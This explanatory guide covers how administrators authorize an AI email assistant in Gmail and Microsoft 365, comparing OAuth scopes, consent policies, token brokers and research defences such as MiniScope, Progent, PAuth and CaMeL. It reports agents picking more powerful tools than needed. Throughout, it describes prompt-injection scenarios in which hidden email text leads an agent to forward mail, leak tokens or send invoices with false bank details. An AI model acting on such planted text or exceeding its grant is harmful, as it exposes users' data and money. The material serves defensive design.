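| Full access | Full-mailbox scope: everything above plus immediate permanent deletion | `EWS.AccessAsUser.All`: full access through Exchange Web Services, an older interface |

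Unlike Google, Microsoft separates permission to write email from permission to send it. Microsoft tells users that `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include permission to send mail. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, by a Microsoft 365 administrator, reproduces that description. An assistant with only `Mail.ReadWrite` could therefore leave a draft for Maria, but Microsoft would block the assistant from sending it.

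A different weakness of `Mail.ReadWrite` is that it allows changes to messages Maria has already received, so an intruder could replace the bank details in a supplier's old email and wait for someone to look them up. From 31 December 2026, Microsoft will require a separate permission, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, before an application can change sensitive parts of a message that is not a draft, including its subject, body and recipients. An administrator must approve that permission. Applications will still be able to edit drafts with `Mail.ReadWrite`, so an assistant like Maria's should not need the new permission.

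For Maria's assistant on Gmail, the administrator could choose between three sets:

- `gmail.readonly` alone. The assistant shows its suggested replies in the vendor's own window, and Maria copies them into Gmail. This is the only set that makes Google itself prevent sending.
- `gmail.readonly` with `gmail.compose`. Drafts appear in Gmail, ready to edit. The assistant can also send mail, whatever the vendor's settings say.
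- `gmail.modify`. The assistant can also move messages to the trash and relabel them, which Maria has not asked it to do.

The first set is the safest, but Maria would have to paste every reply by hand and might give up on the product. The second is the smallest that does what she wants. Its main weakness should matter less once the assistant moves to Google's MCP servers, which ask the user to confirm before an agent sends mail. Until then, an administrator who doesn't trust the vendor to leave drafts unsent should start with the first set.

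The assistant's work does not require permission to change mailbox settings on either service. An application with that permission can create rules that automatically forward Maria's incoming mail outside the firm, even if it has no permission to send mail.

To save attachments, the assistant also needs some access to Maria's cloud storage. Google's `drive.file` scope limits an application to files it created or the user has opened with it, which is enough for filing invoices. Microsoft's `Files.ReadWrite` covers all of Maria's own files. `Files.ReadWrite.All` adds everything colleagues have shared with her, which the assistant doesn't need.

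### Who may approve the grant

Google and Microsoft originally left most of these decisions to the user. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu, Grant and colleagues, 2022) examined how well users kept track of them. In a first survey of 432 Google users, some 89 per cent recalled using their Google account to sign in to another service, and 52 per cent recalled giving a third-party app access to it. Of the 214 participants who returned for a second survey about the connections on their actual accounts, 67 per cent had at least one third-party app connected.

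The two app percentages describe different groups, so the gap between them does not measure forgetting exactly. Participants were most concerned about access to personal details such as their email address, and less concerned about access to their email, calendars or cloud storage. Balash and colleagues suggest that people may extend their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it. The study predates today's agents and did not test employees under a firm's policy, but it gives administrators some reason to doubt that a user who approves access has judged the risk.

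Microsoft lets administrators decide which permissions employees can grant to apps themselves. Microsoft's *Implement and configure consent settings* describes the options. A firm can forbid user consent or let users approve any permission that doesn't require an administrator. It can also let them approve only permissions it has classified as low impact, and only for apps from verified publishers or apps registered in its own Microsoft environment. Alternatively, it can write a custom policy. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* recommends allowing user consent only for apps from verified publishers and only for selected permissions.

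A firm can also let Microsoft manage the consent setting, and Microsoft's documentation conflicts on whether users can then give apps access to their mailboxes. *Implement and configure consent settings* says that they can by default, as do Microsoft's instructions for configuring user consent. But Microsoft's guide to consent policies lists `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadWrite` and even `Mail.ReadBasic` among the permissions that users cannot approve under the Microsoft-managed setting, which is the default for new organisations.

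The second description is current. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced on 2 October 2025 that third-party apps would need an administrator's approval to access mail, calendars, chats and meetings. Microsoft planned to finish the change by late November 2025. The statements that users can approve mailbox access describe the earlier rules.

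Microsoft has tightened the default in three stages. Topedia counts 36 blocked permissions: four for files and sites from August 2025, 24 for mail, calendars, chats and meetings from November 2025, and eight for contacts, people and tasks from June 2026. Microsoft (2026) expected to finish the last stage by early July.

Firms with their own consent policies keep them despite these changes, so a firm that chose years ago to let users approve everything may still allow it. Existing grants also continue, so a colleague who connected a mail assistant in September 2025 can keep using it, while Maria would need approval for the same product today. Her administrator should therefore check the firm's setting rather than assume the new default applies.

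`Mail.Send` is another gap, since it does not appear in Microsoft's list of blocked permissions or in Topedia's table. Under the default, it seems that an employee could let an unfamiliar app send mail in her name without asking anyone, although the app could not read her messages. It could then write to her colleagues from an address they trust. Also by default, Microsoft requires an administrator's approval for requests it judges risky and logs the event. A firm that wants certainty can write a custom policy that omits `Mail.Send`.

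Microsoft also exempts six mail programs, including Apple Mail, Thunderbird and Spark Email, so that employees can keep connecting them without help. The policy identifies each program by its client ID. If the maker of an exempt program added an AI assistant under the same ID, the exemption would still apply.

Administrators who copy those IDs into their own policies risk copying placeholders. Entra Diff's *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reported in August that Microsoft had listed new IDs for all six programs. Its AI-written summary told administrators to compare their settings with the new values. Those values are almost certainly placeholders. They follow an artificial pattern, beginning with `00001111-aaaa-2222`, and Microsoft's consent-policy guide uses the one now shown for Apple Mail as a sample ID for an unrelated service. An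 allowlist built from these values would admit none of the six programs.

A custom policy allows a request that meets every condition in at least one "include" set and matches no "exclude" set. Maria's administrator could write a policy that covers only the assistant's client ID and the permissions it needs, then assign it to her team. Microsoft says it evaluates each policy separately and that only one needs to allow a request, so a strict new policy does not block requests that an older, looser one still allows for the same people.

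When Microsoft refuses Maria's request, she can send it to an administrator from the consent screen if the firm has set up an approval process. If it hasn't, she gets an error message with instructions to ask an administrator. When a firm blocks user consent without offering this process, employees may turn to workarounds, such as forwarding work mail to a personal account, where the firm's policies have no effect.

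When an administrator approves a delegated permission for the whole organisation, the assistant can still act only for people who sign in to it, so the approval does not immediately give it access to all 200 mailboxes. Those who sign in will no longer see a consent screen. To let only Maria use the assistant, the administrator can require that users be assigned to the application and assign only her.

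Google Workspace administrators control access mainly by application. Mynavi News reports that the new agent controls are in the admin console under "Security" and then "API controls", where administrators already manage ordinary apps. They can trust an app, limit it to certain data, or block it. For apps the firm has not reviewed, a separate setting determines whether employees can connect them freely, use them only to sign in, or not use them at all. Free connection is the usual default, so a Google customer who keeps it gives employees more discretion over access to mail than a Microsoft customer on the managed policy.

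For Maria's firm, the safest arrangement on Google would be to block unreviewed apps and allow the assistant only the scopes that the administrator has chosen. If the vendor later asked for `gmail.modify`, Google would block the request until the administrator approved it. Someone would then have to review every new app that employees want, and in a 200-person firm that person may also handle general IT support. Letting employees approve apps that request only sign-in, without access to mail or files, would reduce the number of harmless requests that need review.

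### What app verification establishes

Microsoft and Google both vet some of the applications that ask for access, but passing does not certify that an application is safe. Microsoft's publisher verification mainly concerns identity. It links an application to an organisation with a verified account in Microsoft's partner programme, and the consent screen then shows a badge. Google also reviews the application itself. For access to sensitive data, it checks the developer's ownership of its web domain, its privacy policy and its reasons for requesting each scope. Google classes most scopes that read mail as restricted, and an application that handles restricted data on its own servers generally also needs an independent security assessment.

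These checks make some attacks harder. A firm that accepts only verified publishers would block an application from an attacker who had only registered it under an invented name. But attackers can sometimes pass the check. In January 2023 Microsoft disclosed that criminals had posed as legitimate companies when enrolling in its partner programme, then used their verified status for consent phishing. Microsoft disabled the fraudulent accounts.

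Even a correct verification is little help in predicting what happens later. Thieves took tokens from Drift, a product of a real and established company, and checking the publisher's name would not have prevented the theft. A security assessment may find that stored tokens are poorly protected, but it covers the vendor's systems at one time, and the vendor may change its language model or hire a new subcontractor the following month. A verified publisher's agent may also follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

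Microsoft's low-impact option also accepts apps registered in the firm's own environment, even without a verified publisher. If employees can register apps there, one of them could build a mail agent that qualifies without any outside review. The restriction to low-impact permissions would then matter more than the publisher check.

### Who stores the tokens

The simplest way to store the refresh token that keeps Maria's assistant connected is to keep it with the agent, in the same program or on the same server. No other company is involved, and a thief who breaks into one small deployment gets only the tokens stored there. But the agent itself may be able to read those tokens. If it can run code or open local files, text planted by an attacker might cause it to print a token in a reply or copy one into a log.

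A token broker keeps credentials away from the agent. When the agent requests a message, the broker attaches the token, calls Gmail and returns the text. The agent never holds the token, so it cannot reveal the token even if it follows a stranger's instructions. The broker can also block certain requests and keep its own log of the rest. Some brokers instead give the agent a short-lived access token and withhold only the refresh token. This gives less protection because the agent can call Gmail directly until the access token expires.

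Google Cloud describes an "auth manager" for agents that run on its cloud, which obtains and protects passwords for programs, OAuth client secrets and the tokens that users have delegated to an agent. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity, which it does not share with other workloads, whereas several programs may share one service account. Someone who stole one agent's credential should therefore not gain the identity of other agents.

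The client secret needs similar separation. In a tutorial on building a Workspace agent, Google tells developers to create one client ID for local development and another for the deployed agent. If someone copies the development client's secret from a laptop, it will not work with the refresh tokens of the deployed agent's users.

The main argument against a broker is how much it holds in one place. If all 200 employees at Maria's firm connected their mail, calendar, files and chat through the same broker, it would control 800 connections, and it would probably serve many other firms as well. What a thief could take depends on the kind of breach:

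- A thief who copied the stored refresh tokens and client secrets could read the connected accounts from anywhere until someone revoked the access.
- Encrypting the tokens would protect a stolen copy of the database if the keys were elsewhere. It would not stop a thief who controlled the running service, because the service has to decrypt tokens to use them.
- A thief with one customer's key to the broker might never see a token, but could order the broker to fetch that customer's mail.

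A broker run by a specialist may still be safer than a token file on a small vendor's server. Maria's administrator will rarely be able to inspect either, but can ask whether the company storing the refresh tokens keeps the encryption keys separately, and whose client ID the assistant uses. If the broker registered the client, Maria's consent screen may show the broker's name instead of the assistant's. Google may then log the assistant's requests under an application that many unrelated agents share, and blocking that client ID would disconnect all of them from the firm's accounts.

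## Tying permission to the task

Suppose the administrator lets Maria's assistant send mail as well as draft it, and Maria tells it, "Send the June invoice to the accountant." She wants it to send one message, with one attachment, to one person, but her grant includes `gmail.send`, which permits sending in general. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls sending an operator. An operation is the operator together with its operands, which here are the recipient, the attachment and the text. OAuth scopes govern only operators, so they cannot limit the assistant to the operation Maria asked for.

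With the send scope, and the read access it needs to find the invoice, the assistant could also:

- send the June invoice to a competitor
- send the accountant the payroll file, or any other document it can read
- write to the accountant in Maria's name and ask for payment to a new bank account
- send the invoice to everyone in Maria's address book
- do any of these next month, long after the accountant has the invoice

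Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 per cent of cases.

Google could offer narrower scopes, but there would soon be too many to manage. If Maria writes to 200 people and handles 12 monthly invoices, she would need 2,400 scopes to cover every pairing of recipient and invoice, and none would restrict the text of the message. Sharma and colleagues add that some values do not exist when the user grants access, such as a payment the agent must calculate from a bank balance.

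### Standards that narrow a grant

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets an application describe the access it wants in structured form. The application puts the description in a field called `authorization_details`. For the invoice, the field might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "send_message",
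  "actions": ["send"],
  "to": "accounts@example.com",
  "attachment": "invoice-2026-06.pdf",
  "max_messages": 1
}]
```

The `send_message` type is hypothetical. The standard supplies the general format, and each provider must define and enforce its own types. If Google defined and enforced this one, Maria could approve this specific message on the consent screen instead of giving general permission to send email, and Gmail could reject anything else. A careful design would also identify the attachment by a fingerprint computed from its contents, because the assistant could rename the payroll file to match the invoice.

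The weakness is that someone has to know every value in advance. Sharma and colleagues argue that this amounts to asking the user to confirm each call in a task with many steps. Maria would see one consent screen for the June invoice, another for July's, and another if the accountant asked for a second copy.

Token exchange, the OAuth extension in RFC 8693, helps when several programs share a task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe it as a way to represent delegation and impersonation. An application presents a token it already holds and asks the authorization server for a different one, which may have fewer scopes or work with only one service. The new token can name both Maria and the assistant acting for her, like the final token in Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow. The assistant could then give a text-recognition service a read-only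 token instead of sharing its own.

However, the authorization server can only issue permissions that the provider has defined. If the narrowest permission for sending is `gmail.send`, the exchanged token still lets the agent email anyone.

### Choosing the fewest permissions

One research design, MiniScope, accepts the providers' existing scopes and tries to use as little of them as possible. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take their model from phones, where an app asks for access to something like the camera when it needs it. The system works in four steps:

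1. MiniScope groups an application's tools by the OAuth scopes that permit them. It treats a group that supports more tools as broader and more sensitive.
2. The agent submits a plan of the tools it intends to call.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. Zhu and colleagues formulate this as an integer linear program, a standard method for finding the cheapest combination of yes-or-no choices that meets fixed conditions.
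4. MiniScope asks the user for any permission it does not yet have, then checks every call against the permissions granted. It holds the account credentials itself, out of the agent's reach.

For the invoice, the assistant would plan to search Maria's mail, read a message and send another. `gmail.modify` covers all three actions, but it also lets the assistant move messages to the trash. `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` together cover the plan without that power.

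Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack, with requests written by language models. For comparison, they also had language models choose the permissions. Proprietary models scored only 70 to 83 per cent for optimality, and open-source models 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope added between 1 and 7 per cent to the agent's running time, although the upper figure in the paper's abstract is 6. Using a language model instead was far slower and cost an estimated extra $0.063 per request. MiniScope's solver also found six real connectors with more permission than they needed.

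In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation at rates of 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the kind of user. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the size of the permission sets, the delay and the effort for users, none of which measures how many attacks MiniScope stopped.

The smallest set of permissions also depends on the plan. If the June invoice is in both Maria's mailbox and her cloud storage, the agent could retrieve it with permission to read either mail or files, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such choices with a cost model and does not discuss whether there is a single best answer. The plan also comes from an agent that MiniScope treats as untrusted. If hidden text causes the agent to include a deletion, the solver will find the smallest permission that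 allows deletion, and Maria will have to notice that the task doesn't need it.

A more basic limit, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is that MiniScope does not directly prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted. Once Maria allows sending, the assistant can send the invoice to a stranger.

### Checking the arguments of each call

Progent adds rules about the arguments, the details that accompany each tool call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a check between the agent and its tools. A simplified rule for the invoice would read:

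```text
allow send_email when
  to == "accounts@example.com" and
  attachment == "invoice-2026-06.pdf"
```

Progent checks the rules that forbid a call before the rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an error message with the reason and can try another approach. No language model takes part in this check, so an attacker cannot bypass it with persuasive text.

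A language model writes the rules, because no administrator could prepare them for every request Maria might make. It drafts the first policy from her request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any mail. At that point the accountant's address may be unknown, so the policy may have to change during the task. After a tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

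A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true, then compares the two policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, and let *P′* be the proposed policy. Progent applies the change automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Progent requires approval for any policy change that would allow something the old policy blocked. Replacing the accountant's address with another one counts as such an expansion, even though the policy would still allow only one recipient. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

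Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, including email, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. When the agent used GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, while the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

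In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low attack rates were therefore achieved without anyone checking for suspicious expansions or refusing them. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which on its own reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. Progent also makes extra language model calls to write and revise its policies, which adds to the cost of each task.

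*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and because a hostile tool result may lead the update step to loosen them. The solver prevents any loosening without approval, but it cannot verify that the first policy was right. If a rule names the wrong recipient, Progent will still enforce it.

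### Deriving permission from the request

Progent and MiniScope can both run beside the agent, which means that Gmail still sees an ordinary request with a broad token. Sharma and colleagues move the check to the service that carries out the action. Their design, PAuth, treats the user's request as the authorization for exactly the operations it requires:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it.
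2. The agent's software sends the signed text to each service involved.
3. A language model at each service translates the text into simple program code. It has no access to mail or web pages, so a stranger's message cannot influence the translation.
4. Ordinary software extracts from that code the calls this service should expect, including how to calculate each value. Sharma and colleagues call this description a slice.
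5. The service compares every incoming call with its slice. If they differ, it asks the user.

Some values come from other services, and the agent might falsify them before passing them on. PAuth therefore has each service sign the values it returns, along with a record of how it produced them. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase checks the signature and the condition, divides the balance by four and permits a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay $300 to someone else, the user is consulted.

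The test set, AuthBench, contains 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that depart from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. Sharma and colleagues adapted four of its five groups of tasks from AgentDojo. PAuth stopped all 634 of these calls by referring them to the user. It let 71 of the 100 tasks proceed without a question in their original wording, and all 100 after the researchers filled in missing details. The abstract's claim that PAuth authorises every legitimate task therefore applies to the reworded set. The test replayed correct sequences of calls, so it measured whether PAuth would interrupt a task, not whether an agent could complete it.

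Each service involved in a task pays separately for the language model, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. In return, the user does not have to confirm each call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 at least five.

Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are rare and will nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because PAuth refers anything unexpected to the user. This argument is persuasive for a garbled address, which would match no real call, but less so for an omission. If the model left out the condition about the $1,000 balance, Chase would permit a payment that the user had ruled out.

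### Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which acts at an earlier point, when a stranger's text first influences the agent. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model receives Maria's request and plans the steps: find the June invoice, look up the accountant's address, and send the message. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as her email, and extracts the details the plan needs. That material cannot add a step to the plan, so if a message contains a hidden order to forward the whole mailbox, the agent has no step that would carry it out.

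The attacker may still be able to corrupt a detail. If the plan takes the accountant's address from a recent message, a forged message could supply a different one, and the agent would send the attachment to the wrong person even though the plan was correct. CaMeL therefore tracks where data came from and applies rules about where it may go. For example, a rule might block sending an attachment to an address found only in an unverified message. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone has to write such rules in advance, and that the rules do not depend on the particular task.

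This separation is harder to add to an existing product than a check on tool calls. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and affects how well the agent completes tasks. Progent needs only a module between the agent and its tools.

The table applies the designs to Maria's invoice, on the assumption that Progent's rules name the accountant's address.

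| Attempted action | Send scope, with or without MiniScope | Progent | PAuth | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the June invoice to a stranger | Allowed | Blocked | Maria decides | Blocked if a rule rejects the source of the address |
| The assistant sends the payroll file to the accountant | Allowed | Blocked if a rule names the attachment | Maria decides | Depends on the rules for payroll data |
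| The assistant adds false bank details to the accountant's message | Allowed | Allowed unless a rule fixes the text | Maria decides | Depends on the rules for message text |
| A thief sends mail with a copied Gmail token | Allowed | Allowed, since the thief avoids the check | Maria decides, if Gmail runs the check | Allowed, since the thief avoids the check |

### Narrowing authority between agents

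Maria's assistant might have one agent read the scanned invoice and another send the message. Each should receive only the authority its part requires, a principle that security researchers call attenuation. If the assistant shares its own token with both, the agent that reads the scan can also send mail.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a system that works out an agent's authority afresh at each request, from a record of who has delegated to whom. An agent may use a resource only if three conditions hold:

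- A person who may use the resource stands at the start of the chain of delegation.
- Every delegation from that person to the agent is still valid.
- The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation's data that includes the resource.

Only agents that appear in both the chain and the permitted area have access. A delegation can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time, a requirement that several people approve it, or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on. With a limit of zero, the agent that reads the invoice could not pass the delegation to another agent.

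In Ibrahim and Li's example, a developer delegates a coding project to a planning agent. The planner lets one agent read the design document and another change the code. If the document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code, the reading agent may be misled, but it doesn't have permission to publish anything.

That protection is weaker for the invoice, because the task includes sending. The reading agent could be deceived into reporting a false address for the accountant. The sending agent could then send the invoice there, and neither agent would have exceeded its permissions. Separating the agents limits what each can do directly, but the sending agent still needs a rule about acceptable recipients.

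Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, every agent's access traces back to a person with the right permission, a valid delegation chain and an active session. They do not prove that each agent has less authority than the one before it. They leave the policy designer to define what counts as narrower authority, since that varies with the subject. Reading one message is narrower than reading a whole mailbox, but sending one message is neither narrower nor broader than reading one.

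The experiments measured speed and memory. In simulated systems modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and about 780,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

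Another way to prevent authority from growing is to set a limit for the entire task at the start. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes software that does this for coding agents, fixing the limit before the agent sees any project files or tool results. When the agent later delegates work to a sub-agent, it proposes how much of that authority to pass on. For the invoice, the limit might be permission to read one file and send one message, however many agents took part. Some tokens can enforce a similar restriction cryptographically. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe designs in which an agent can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, but no later agent can expand the permission. They caution that a language model may still choose the starting scope, and the cryptography doesn't correct a bad choice.

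An agent can also gain authority by acquiring new credentials. If Maria's assistant opened an account with an electronic-signature service to get the invoice approved, it would receive a credential outside her Gmail grant. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining such credentials until a separate check establishes what they allow. In a test, their reference model accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. For the same check to work in practice, real services would have to supply reliable evidence of what a credential allows.

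### When the request is unclear or the plan changes

In a request to an agent, "the accountant" might mean the firm's own bookkeeper or an outside practice. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, because OAuth would give an agent too much authority even if the request were clear. They are right about OAuth, but permission derived from a request cannot be more precise than the request.

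One of the researchers' original test tasks asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels. For the test, they reworded it to include the colleague's name, her email address and the two channels. Maria's assistant would have to find such details itself, rewrite Maria's request and ask her to confirm the new version. A compromised assistant could insert the wrong address while rewriting the request, and PAuth relies on the user to review each task carefully.

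Even a clear request may not cover everything that happens during the task. Suppose the accountant's mailbox sends an automatic reply saying that she is on leave until August and that invoices should go to a colleague. The reply may be genuine, or an attacker may have written it. Under MiniScope, the assistant could resend the invoice without asking, because Maria has already allowed sending. Progent would classify the new address as an expansion, and PAuth would find that it did not match the request. Both would ask a person to decide, unless the firm had set Progent to approve or reject expansions automatically. None of these systems can determine whether the colleague is genuine.

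Zhou and Zhang point out that a message can provide information without authorizing anything. The automatic reply might lead the assistant to look for another contact, but the firm's directory would be a better source for that contact's address.

When an action is delayed, the conditions under which someone approved it can change before it runs. If a user schedules an invoice to be emailed on Monday and their firm changes accountants the Friday before, a check made at the time of scheduling will be out of date. The software should check again when it sends the message.

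### Harmful content in a permitted message

A message with the right recipient and attachment can still do damage if its text gives false bank details or quotes a confidential salary figure that the assistant found during its search. Progent's rules can restrict the text, but in Shi and colleagues' own example, the rule for Slack messages restricts the recipient but not the text. They state that Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs or that change only what the agent writes.

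PAuth is stricter, but it cannot predict text that a language model will compose, so it treats such text as matching nothing. Every message that the assistant wrote in its own words would therefore lead to a question for Maria. For routine work, the firm could avoid this with a simple rule requiring an exact sentence, such as "Please find attached the June invoice", but a reply to a complaint cannot be standardised in this way.

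Harm can also build up over many permitted actions. The assistant might send the accountant 30 documents over a month, each for a plausible reason, and together they could reveal far more than Maria intended. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in authorization for agents.

### Who has to run the check

A mail provider that adopted PAuth would have to run a language model for each task and read the text of the user's request. Gmail already holds Maria's mail, but other services in the same task would also see her request. Sharma and colleagues suggest that services handling highly sensitive matters adopt PAuth directly. For other services, a firm could run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens, checks each call and forwards the permitted ones as ordinary requests. This requires no change at Google, but the intermediary,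 like a token broker, concentrates risk.

A vendor can add Progent or MiniScope without waiting for the provider. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to widely used agent frameworks, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, with small changes to the code. They also built a version that users can place between an existing agent and its tools, but it cannot check tools built into the agent.

PAuth, MiniScope, Progent and CaMeL remain research prototypes, and the controls in general use are broader. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends managed identities and role-based permissions. An audit in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common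 agent frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has, but do not by default check whether each call is authorised. Amazon's AgentCore, a commercial service for running agents, is closer to Progent. According to Sharma and colleagues, it enforces rules written in the policy language Cedar and can translate ordinary language into those rules.

Maria's administrator can therefore ask the vendor whether any code outside the language model compares the recipient and attachment with the user's request before the assistant sends a message. If not, the assistant's permission to send email lets it send any file it can read to any address.

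## Checks and human confirmation before an action

If the vendor has no such code, any further check has to come from outside the assistant. Google can check a request after a valid token arrives and before the action happens, and so can a gateway, which is a service between agents and the tools they call.

### One message on its way out

Suppose the assistant has found the June invoice and asks Gmail to send it to the accountant, who works for an outside practice. Suppose also that the vendor has the partner access that Google currently requires for sending mail through its new agent servers. The request could meet these checks, though not necessarily in this order:

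1. A gateway identifies the agent. Google Cloud's Agent Gateway, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, looks the agent up in a registry, refuses outbound connections that no rule allows and screens the request for prompt injection.
2. Google applies the firm's policy. The administrator may have blocked the application or limited its scopes.
3. Google searches the message for material that should stay inside the firm, using the administrator's data loss prevention (DLP) rules. These typically look for patterns such as card numbers, or for files labelled confidential.
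4. A recipient rule compares the address with an approved list, or simply checks whether it belongs to the firm.
5. Google counts the request against a quota.
6. Google asks Maria to confirm.
7. Gmail sends the message. According to Mynavi News, Google logs both the agent's action and the user's approval.

Each check catches different mistakes. If the assistant attached the payroll file instead, a DLP rule could stop it, provided someone had labelled the file or the rule recognised salary data. Dotekomanie's *Google zpřístupňuje Workspace pro AI agenty* (2026) reports that a firm's existing DLP rules apply to agents automatically, but a 200-person firm may have none. An approved list of recipients would stop the invoice from going to a stranger. It would also block Maria's first reply to every new customer, so most firms could use such a list only for agents with a narrow job.

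False bank details in an invoice are the hardest to catch. The recipient is correct, the request is within quota, and a DLP rule detects nothing unusual because invoices normally contain bank details. The only remaining check is Maria's confirmation, which helps only if she compares the account number with one she trusts.

### Google's announcement of 24 November 2026

Until recently, Google had no standard way to ask the user a question when an agent called Gmail. The agent sent plain web requests to the same REST interfaces as any other app. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announces two managed routes for agents, along with new usage tiers and contract terms.

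The first route is a set of MCP servers that Google hosts for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. Google plans to add one for Keep, its note-taking app. The second is the Workspace CLI, a command-line tool for agents that run on a developer's own computer or in an isolated environment. Google published an earlier command-line tool in March, but only as an example for developers and without official support, according to Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents*. Google says both new routes have built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls.

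The MCP servers can do less than the REST interfaces. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) compares the two and finds the largest gaps in Gmail and Drive. The public Gmail server can search mail, read threads, create drafts and apply labels, but it cannot download attachments or add them to drafts. Only partners can use the tools for sending, replying, forwarding and editing drafts. Without partner access, Maria's assistant could no longer file attachments, which was part of the reason for connecting it. If she asked for a change to a draft, it would have to write a second one and leave the first one in place.

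The new terms, called the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, also limit vendors to processing Workspace data for tasks the user has authorised, and require them to delete the data when the user disconnects. Vendors may not train or evaluate models on it, scrape it automatically or use it to build a product that competes with Workspace. A separate 30-day limit covers what Google calls "Google Technical Information", which includes memory indexes, user profiles and vector embeddings (numerical summaries of text that software uses for searching). Help Net Security describes this as a fixed limit, and Smith as a cap that Google can impose.

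An assistant that indexed Maria's 40,000 messages to answer questions about old contracts might therefore have to rebuild the index every month. The limit would reduce what a thief could find on the vendor's servers. But the vendor only promises by contract to follow it, and Google cannot see what the vendor stores after the text leaves Gmail.

The changes take effect in stages:

- On 1 May 2026 Google introduced new quotas for new projects that use the Gmail, Calendar and Drive interfaces.
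- On 24 November 2026 it released the MCP servers, the CLI and two usage tiers. Mynavi News expected the rollout to take about two weeks.
- From 1 February 2027 agents must use the managed routes.
- From 1 April 2027 Google charges for the higher usage tier.

In May, Google promised developers 90 days' notice before any charges. The November announcement gave them 128 days' notice of the charges, but only 69 days to move their agents to the new routes.

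Google has also announced other controls but has not given dates for them, including approvals that expire, a page where users can review and revoke an agent's access, and a way to keep outside agents away from chosen messages, files and folders. The last would let Maria's administrator allow the assistant to read her mail except for anything about salaries. Gmail's scopes don't allow that exception.

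### Quotas and what they cost

The free Standard tier allows 5,000 MCP requests a day for each project and each Workspace service, according to Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an*. The project belongs to whoever registered the application, usually the vendor, so all the vendor's customers share one allowance. If Maria's assistant makes 400 calls a day, all to Gmail, the allowance covers only 12 users like her. The real number may be lower because one MCP operation can count as several requests, according to Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive*.

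Google's *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (2026) predicted that fewer than 1 per cent of active developers would need more than the standard allowance. That may be true, but the figure counts developers rather than users, and the developer of a commercial mail assistant with a few hundred customers would be in the 1 per cent.

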